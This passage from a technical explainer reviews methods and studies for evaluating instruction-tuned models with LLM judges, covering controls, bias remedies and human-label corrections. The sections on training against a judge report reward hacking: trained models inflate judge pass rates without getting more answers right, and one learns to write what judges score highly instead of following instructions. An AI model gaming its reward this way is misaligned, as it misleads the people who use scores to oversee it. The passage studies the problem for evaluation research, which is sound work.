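Each model was checked in two ways, 12 times during training. One was to measure perplexity on held-out examples. For the other, the model answered 100 held-out instructions, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

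The response ratio was the most reliable predictor. Examples with relatively long answers gave clearly lower perplexity, and the judge scored the models tuned on them near the top in all four pairings of model and dataset. Alignment looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle group did best. That group contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios. After the researchers removed those examples, the middle group lost its advantage, which suggests that the response ratio had caused it.

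The judge's scores support this conclusion only weakly, because their confidence intervals overlapped heavily, as Necula and colleagues expected so early in training. The sample was also small. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, for example, the average of 100 scores would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, enough to hide a modest difference between groups. Each run used a single random seed, so the study didn't measure how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

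The design could also miss false answers. The judge didn't receive the correct answers that come with both datasets, and a reference answer usually makes wrong answers easier to catch. Its prompt included an instruction not to reward length or polish when the task didn't call for them, but the study has no human scores or deliberately bad answers to show whether that worked. This matters because, in FLAN, the median answer had 24.5 tokens in the group with the highest response ratios and 3 in the rest. A model tuned on the high group may therefore write fuller answers whether or not they are more often right.

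Perplexity cannot fully replace the judge. Long answers contribute more tokens to the perplexity calculation, which may favour a model trained on long answers.

### Training on the judge's scores

In reinforcement learning with a judge, a model writes several answers to each instruction, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Repeating this thousands of times selects for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 16 checkpoints does.

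Zhou tested a related method in which Qwen3-4B judged its own answers to school mathematics problems, without reference answers, and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In one run, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%, which means that its specificity in the pass-rate equation fell from 0.35 to 0.09. This fall produced an apparent gain of about 22 points.

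Other judges made many of the same mistakes. A Llama judge's acceptance of the wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. Even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between the judge's score and the truth hardly changed. The problem therefore came from the reward rather than the training method.

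The more often a model answers wrongly, the more the judge's pass rate can overstate its accuracy. If the model is right 84% of the time, the pass rate can be at most 16 points too high, and in a test at that level it was about 9 points too high. Results also varied between runs; with Gemma 3 12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three runs out of five.

When Qwen3-4B, acting as the judge, had to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, it accepted about 1% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem and match the answer exactly, so it can't be used for open-ended tasks such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii.

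### Reasoning judges and a stronger judge as a check

For open-ended instructions, researchers often check the trained model with a second, stronger judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then used each judge's scores to train three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had gpt-oss-120b score the trained models' answers to 1,000 new instructions.

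Nearly all the trained models eventually got close to the maximum of 9 from the judge that had trained them. The stronger judge's scores depended on the kind of training judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with the stronger judge | Stronger judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
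| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the stronger judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the stronger judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement on a fixed set of answers (Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect) did not predict what happened when a model trained against that judge. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement in the table but failed, and the 4B reasoning judge seemed to succeed despite having the lowest.

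The success was partly illusory. The stronger judge's scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the model that started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that it had learned to write what judges score highly instead of following the instructions. The stronger judge still gave these outputs high scores after its prompt was revised several times.

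The same model won 89.6% of comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, more than Gemini 2.5 did (85.2%). Arena-Hard used different instructions, pairwise comparison and another judge, GPT-4.1, so an independent judge on an independent benchmark can still be wrong. The models that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not do as well there. The experiment also does not show how often judges are misled this way in ordinary fine-tuning, which may involve far less training against a judge. But a researcher who had looked only at the scores would have reported a large gain, and reading a sample of outputs was enough to show that the gain was not real.

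### When the judge and the model make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how much a judge favours models that resemble it. Nine judges marked open-ended answers from 39 models, both base and instruction-tuned, to questions from MMLU-Pro. They had no reference answers. The researchers calculated each model's similarity to each judge from a multiple-choice version of the same questions:

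similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models each get 60% of four-option questions right, they agree by chance on about 41%. If they actually agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.4. The researchers' version also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

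The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

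If a judge favors models similar to itself, tuning that makes a model more like the judge could inflate the measured gain. This seems most likely when the judge, or a close relative, wrote or selected the training data, because the tuned model may then repeat the judge's mistakes. Choosing a judge from another company may not solve the problem. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, and the trend was stronger for instruction-tuned models. These findings are all correlations, and the researchers note that a causal test would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

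### Judges trained on older models' answers

A judge can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained nine judges, using three language models and three training methods. Each judge was trained to pick the correct one of two answers to a competition-style mathematics problem. The training answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems.

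All nine judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, on answers from newer models, which solved 42% to 50% of the problems. Retraining on the newer models' answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the drop came from outdated training data. Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the newer answers than on the older ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge.

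Retraining changed the judges' accuracy on older answers only slightly, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Nearly all the judges scored lower on questions they hadn't seen in training, with drops of up to 10.2 points, so a fine-tuned judge's results on familiar questions overstate its accuracy on a new test.

Singh and colleagues always took both answers in a pair from the same model, so they did not measure a judge's errors in comparing an old model with a new one. If a judge is more accurate on the old model's answers than on the new model's, its unequal error rates distort the measured gain.

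### When training on judge scores improves other results

Training against a judge can also produce gains that appear outside that judge's own scores. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on scores from each of five judges. Each judge used a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. On HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical questions, the base model scored 0.257 and the trained models scored 0.296 to 0.339. GPT-4o mini graded the answers. It was also the training judge for one of the five models, but the other four were trained with a different judge.

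Some of the trained models wrote much longer answers. On a subset of 1,000 questions with a length limit, the base model averaged 1,610 characters and the model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 4,260. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, 97% of answers hit the limit, and the score fell to 0.208, below the base model's 0.266. But length doesn't explain every gain. One model, kept to 1,815 characters by a penalty for long answers, scored 0.314, higher than the same training without the penalty. Its training judge was GPT-4o mini, which makes this a weaker check than the others.

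The choice of judge can change how many questions a model gets right as well as how its answers read. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6% depending on which judge had supplied the training scores.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller average gain under a second judge than under the one used in training. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash both to train a model and to evaluate it, then had GPT-5.4-mini score fresh answers to the same 81 prompts. Under GPT-5.4-mini, the average score rose from 0.772 to 0.795 and the number of perfect scores rose from 25 to 26, compared with 21 to 30 under Gemini. Some of the improvement carried over to IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions. The researchers treat these results as supporting evidence rather than confirmation.

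Models can also learn from another model's imperfect labels. In an experiment from the similarity study, larger models trained on labels from smaller ones. Measured against correct answers on 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the smaller models that supplied the labels. Training on correct labels gave 86.3%. The gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes, so a supervisor whose weaknesses differ from the trained model's may teach it more as well as judge it more fairly.

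A more accurate judge doesn't always train a better model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges either mark each criterion true or false or rate it from 0 to 10, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models. When the smaller gpt-oss-20b was the training judge, its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts but produced better models in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produced fewer ties, so training could distinguish between more answers. Most of the differences were small, and the training judge and the grader came from the same family, so shared preferences may account for some of the advantage.

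## Designing a comparison that separates relevance from fluency

Suppose a researcher has tuned a base model on 1,000 instructions with answers and wants to know what the tuning changed. The base and tuned models answer the same 1,000 new instructions, and a judge scores the answers. If each answer gets a single score, a rise after tuning could come from better prose, more relevant answers or more correct ones. To tell these apart, the researcher has to do some preparation before the judging starts.

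### Giving the base model a fair run

The base model needs a prompt that shows what an answer looks like, such as a few example questions and answers. It also needs a stopping rule, such as ending the output at the first marker that opens a new question. Both models should have the same maximum output length.

Decoding settings can change a base model's score by several points out of ten, so the researcher should choose them on a separate set of instructions and try the same number of settings for the tuned model. This is fairer than using identical settings for both, since the tuned model is designed for a chat template that the base model may not be able to interpret.

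Running the base model a second time, with the bare instruction and default settings, provides a second baseline for measuring the gain from fine-tuning. The gain over this baseline measures the improvement in usefulness as deployed, while the gain over the well-prompted run is closer to the change in ability.

Adding a third model, made by response tuning on the same answers without the instructions, takes one more training run but shows how much of the gain depends on training with instructions. If the judge passes 20% of the base model's answers, 42% of the response-tuned model's and 46% of the instruction-tuned model's, then 22 of the 26 points gained did not require training on instructions.

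### Controls with known verdicts

The researcher then mixes in answers whose right verdict is already known:

| Control | How to make it | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Have a person write or check it | Pass |
| Random swap | Take an answer to a randomly chosen instruction | Fail on relevance |
| Near swap | Take an answer to a similar instruction | Fail on relevance |
| Altered answer | Change one fact in a good answer | Pass on relevance, fail on correctness |

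The swapped answers should come from both models in equal numbers. Swapping leaves the prose unchanged, so it shows whether the judge is more lenient towards one model's writing. If the judge passes 4 of 100 swapped answers from the base model and 15 of 100 from the tuned one, it wrongly passes the tuned model's answers more often. This test needs no human labels. If the judge passes none of 100, its true error rate on swapped answers could still be as high as 3%. Someone should read the swapped answers that pass, since a short answer such as "Positive" can fit its new instruction by accident.

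Having a judge score answers known to be good can reveal whether the judge is faulty. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four judges score human-written reference answers in 27 languages. With a plain prompt, Gemma 3 27B gave the question-answering references an average of 2.29 out of 5. Other prompts brought its scores close to the other judges' scores. Without this control, a researcher could have attributed the low scores to the models being tested.

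Salinas and colleagues used a check that required less work when they compared 4,480 judge configurations. Before using any of their 80 prompts, they made sure that a small judge could tell an obviously good answer from an obviously bad one, whichever came first.

Controls only show how the judge treats the errors they contain, and real mistakes are often subtler.

### Asking about relevance first

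The judge should first decide, yes or no, whether the answer addresses the instruction. In a second call, it should judge whether the answer is correct, using a reference answer if there is one, and in a third, how well the answer reads. An answer that fails on relevance counts as a failure however well it is written.

The calls should be separate because one mark can influence the next. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges score one criterion at a time in its main runs to avoid halo effects, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. It's less clear that LLM judges are more prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, first found more halo in judges than in the human markers who showed little of it. When the audit calibrated judges and people together, no judge showed more halo than the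 more halo-prone of the two human markers.

A false answer can still be relevant. "Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*" correctly passes the relevance question, so only the correctness question can rule it out. Each question also wrongly rules out some good answers. If both have a sensitivity of 0.95 and their errors are independent, about 10% of good answers fail at least one.

### Rubrics, panels and debates

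The judge's criteria should also stay fixed across comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, suspected that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. They then measured the share of pairs on which the two orders gave conflicting verdicts, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

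The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six different models and on 25% when they all came from one model. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, the first measure fell by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%.

Panels of three judges helped less reliably. Compared with its best member, a panel of strong judges reduced conflicting verdicts by 7% on the easier pairs and 2% on the harder ones. A panel of weaker judges reduced them by 13% and 4%, respectively.

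Debates, in which several copies of one model argue before giving a verdict, mostly increased the rate of conflicting verdicts. With Qwen3-4B, the rate rose from 13% to 33% on the easier pairs and from 39% to 65% on the harder ones. The exception was Qwen3-30B on the harder pairs, where the rate fell from 65% to 52%. But the same model's rate was only 41% in the main results, so the drop may reflect an unusually high starting rate.

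These figures all measure consistency. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures, so a fixed rubric can also make a judge consistently wrong.

### Hiding the models and reversing the order

The judge shouldn't see the models' names or any leftover template markers. Formatting can also reveal which model wrote an answer, and several judges favour markdown, so the researcher should convert both models' answers to plain text unless the instruction asks for a particular layout. Even then, a base model's answers may still be recognisable by their abrupt endings.

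Soumik compared several remedies for judge bias in a study published in April 2026, with tests run a year earlier. One remedy was to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts differed. Another was to have the judge reason step by step, a third was to add a rubric with five criteria, and a combined version used all three. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict as people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

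| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. Each figure has a margin of about 5 points, and nothing clearly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three of the gains survive a correction for testing so many combinations. The doubtful one is Claude's gain from reasoning.)

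Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined prompt did best and was the cheapest paid option, at about $0.001 per comparison, or $1 for the 1,000 instructions in the worked example. Claude Sonnet 4 would have cost about $15.

The results were different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other often only looks better:

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Reasoning | Combined |
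|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

Judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar because conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. LLMBar has no ties, so a judge that was right in only one order got no credit. Extra ties could help on MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, while four of the five judges did so for only 3% or 4% with the plain prompt. A win rate counts a tie as half a win, which is the average of the two conflicting verdicts, so the loss on LLMBar is no reason to show each pair in only one order when measuring a win rate. Salinas and colleagues found that averaging the two orders improved agreement with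 people.

Reasoning is harder to recommend in general. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points, but Salinas and colleagues, whose search used older open models, found that asking for an explanation made judges worse. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt depended more on which judge received it than on the prompt. For instance, writing the prompt in the language of the answer raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. A remedy therefore needs testing on the judge that will use it.

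A judge's agreement with people can improve while its biases remain. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement more than any other judge's, but Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its slight preference for shorter answers (−0.12) became a preference for longer ones (+0.14). Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown to 0.49.

### Scoring models separately or side by side

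Scores from separate calls may not be comparable, even with the same judge and prompt. Giles Thomas's January 2026 blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30* compared nine small models built like GPT-2, two with OpenAI's original weights and seven that Thomas had trained. Thomas fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, and GPT-5.1 scored its answers from 0 to 100 with a reference answer in the prompt.

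One instruction was to name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, and one model answered "Sarah Palin". GPT-5.1 usually scored this answer 0 but sometimes gave it a little more, on the grounds that Palin is at least a real person. A model could therefore gain or lose points depending on which call included its answer.

Thomas then put all nine answers to each instruction in one prompt, in shuffled order, so the judge scored them together. In the table, a lower test loss means the model predicts unseen text better.

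| Model | Test loss | Scored separately | Scored side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI medium | 3.231 | 38.53 | 39.64 |
| OpenAI small | 3.500 | 22.98 | 16.66 |
| FineWeb, cloud, A100 40 GB | 3.674 | 17.09 | 16.50 |
| FineWeb, cloud, H100 | 3.725 | 11.98 | 11.59 |
| FineWeb, cloud, A100 80 GB | 3.730 | 11.71 | 11.23 |
| FineWeb, cloud, B200 | 3.771 | 13.89 | 11.59 |
| FineWeb, local | 3.944 | 16.01 | 11.32 |
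| FineWeb-Edu, local, longer training | 4.135 | 14.55 | 16.41 |
| FineWeb-Edu, local | 4.167 | 16.86 | 15.77 |

The small OpenAI model lost more than 6 points and one of the FineWeb-Edu models gained almost 2. Among Thomas's own seven models, the rank correlation between low test loss and a high score was close to zero in both sets of scores. The scores could still be right, since loss doesn't measure answer quality. Thomas suggests that the FineWeb-Edu models learned more facts because their training text was more educational, but found no way to test this.

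Side-by-side scoring fixes one problem, because when two models both answer "Sarah Palin", the same judge now scores both answers in the same call. It doesn't make the judge stricter about fluent mistakes, and each score now depends partly on which other answers are in the prompt. A judge's preference can also change depending on whether it scores answers separately or compares them in pairs. Feng and colleagues tested both formats, and even the most consistent judge's results matched on only 78% of the easier pairs and 42% of the harder ones.

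The change in format may not explain all of the movement in Thomas's scores, because Thomas also tuned the models again before the second scoring. Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* shows how much retuning can affect scores, in a follow-up with 13 models and GPT-5.4 as the judge. When GPT-5.4 scored the same answers three times, no model's score varied by much more than 2 points. After Thomas repeated the fine-tuning and generated new answers, the small OpenAI model's average score rose from 19.0 to 24.9, and one of Thomas's own models fell from 17.1 to 13.6. Rerunning only the judge would have missed most of this variation. To compare two tuning methods rather than two finished models, a researcher needs to repeat the fine-tuning several times with each method.

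### What human labels buy

The controls contain artificial mistakes, so people still have to label a sample of real answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* likewise advises measuring error rates separately for each pairing of model and judge.

In the invented example from the discussion of pass rates, the judge passes 46% of the tuned model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75. If people label 100 bad answers, the standard error of the specificity is

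√(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043, or 4.3 points

The correction formula carries this uncertainty into the estimated share of good answers. A small change in Sp changes the corrected score by (Se − q) / (Se + Sp − 1)² times as much. Here that factor is 0.49 / 0.49 = 1, so the corrected score changes by about as much as the specificity. If the true specificity is one standard error higher, the corrected score is 34% instead of 30%, and if it is one standard error lower, the score is 25%. From this source alone, a 95% interval extends about 8.5 points either way, and halving that margin takes 400 labelled bad answers.

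The bad answers are worth more labels than the good ones here, because the judge makes more mistakes on them. Lee and colleagues give an approximate rule for the best ratio of bad to good:

(1/q − 1) × √((1 − Sp) / (1 − Se))

For the tuned model, this ratio is about 2.6. A random sample of 200 answers would contain about 140 bad and 60 good, a ratio of 2.3, so random sampling comes close. Random sampling also lets the researcher use PPI++, which adjusts the human pass rate with the judge's marks. The table compares three uses of the same 200 random labels per model, assuming that the judge marks an unlimited number of answers and that the two samples are independent.

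| Method | 95% margin for the tuned model's score | 95% margin for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.4 points | 9.0 points |
| Correction with Se and Sp | 7.6 points | 8.3 points |
| PPI++ | 4.9 points | 5.7 points |

With PPI++, 200 human labels per model give about the same precision as 500 without a judge. Real judges may reduce the number of labels needed by much less. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the 90% intervals from PPI++ and similar methods averaged 27 to 30 points wide. If people label both models' answers to the same instructions, the human labels alone also become more precise, so the judge adds less, as in Li's simulation with coding agents.

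Human labels also contain errors. Feng and colleagues had different people, all at graduate level, judge the two orders of each pair, and the verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easier pairs and 33.2% of the harder ones. Having two people label part of the sample shows how serious the problem is. Giving them reference answers should help them catch fluent mistakes, but neither step helps if both people believe the same falsehood.

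### Reporting the result

The report should give each criterion its own line. These figures extend the invented example, with margins based on 200 human labels per model:

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads well | 70% | 96% | +26 ± 6.9 |
| Addresses the instruction | 62% | 88% | +26 ± 8.1 |
| Relevant and correct | 30% | 30% | 0 ± 9.0 |
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 32% | 46% | +14 |

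The tuned model writes better and stays on topic more often, but there is no sign that it gives more good answers. The share of relevant answers that are correct fell from 48% to 34%.

Fiedler recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. If both models answered the same instructions, the calculation should keep their answers paired. The intervals in the table cover the choice of instructions but not the variation between fine-tuning runs that Thomas found.

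The report should also include the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and its pass rates on the swapped answers. If the judge barely distinguishes one model's good answers from its bad ones, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.
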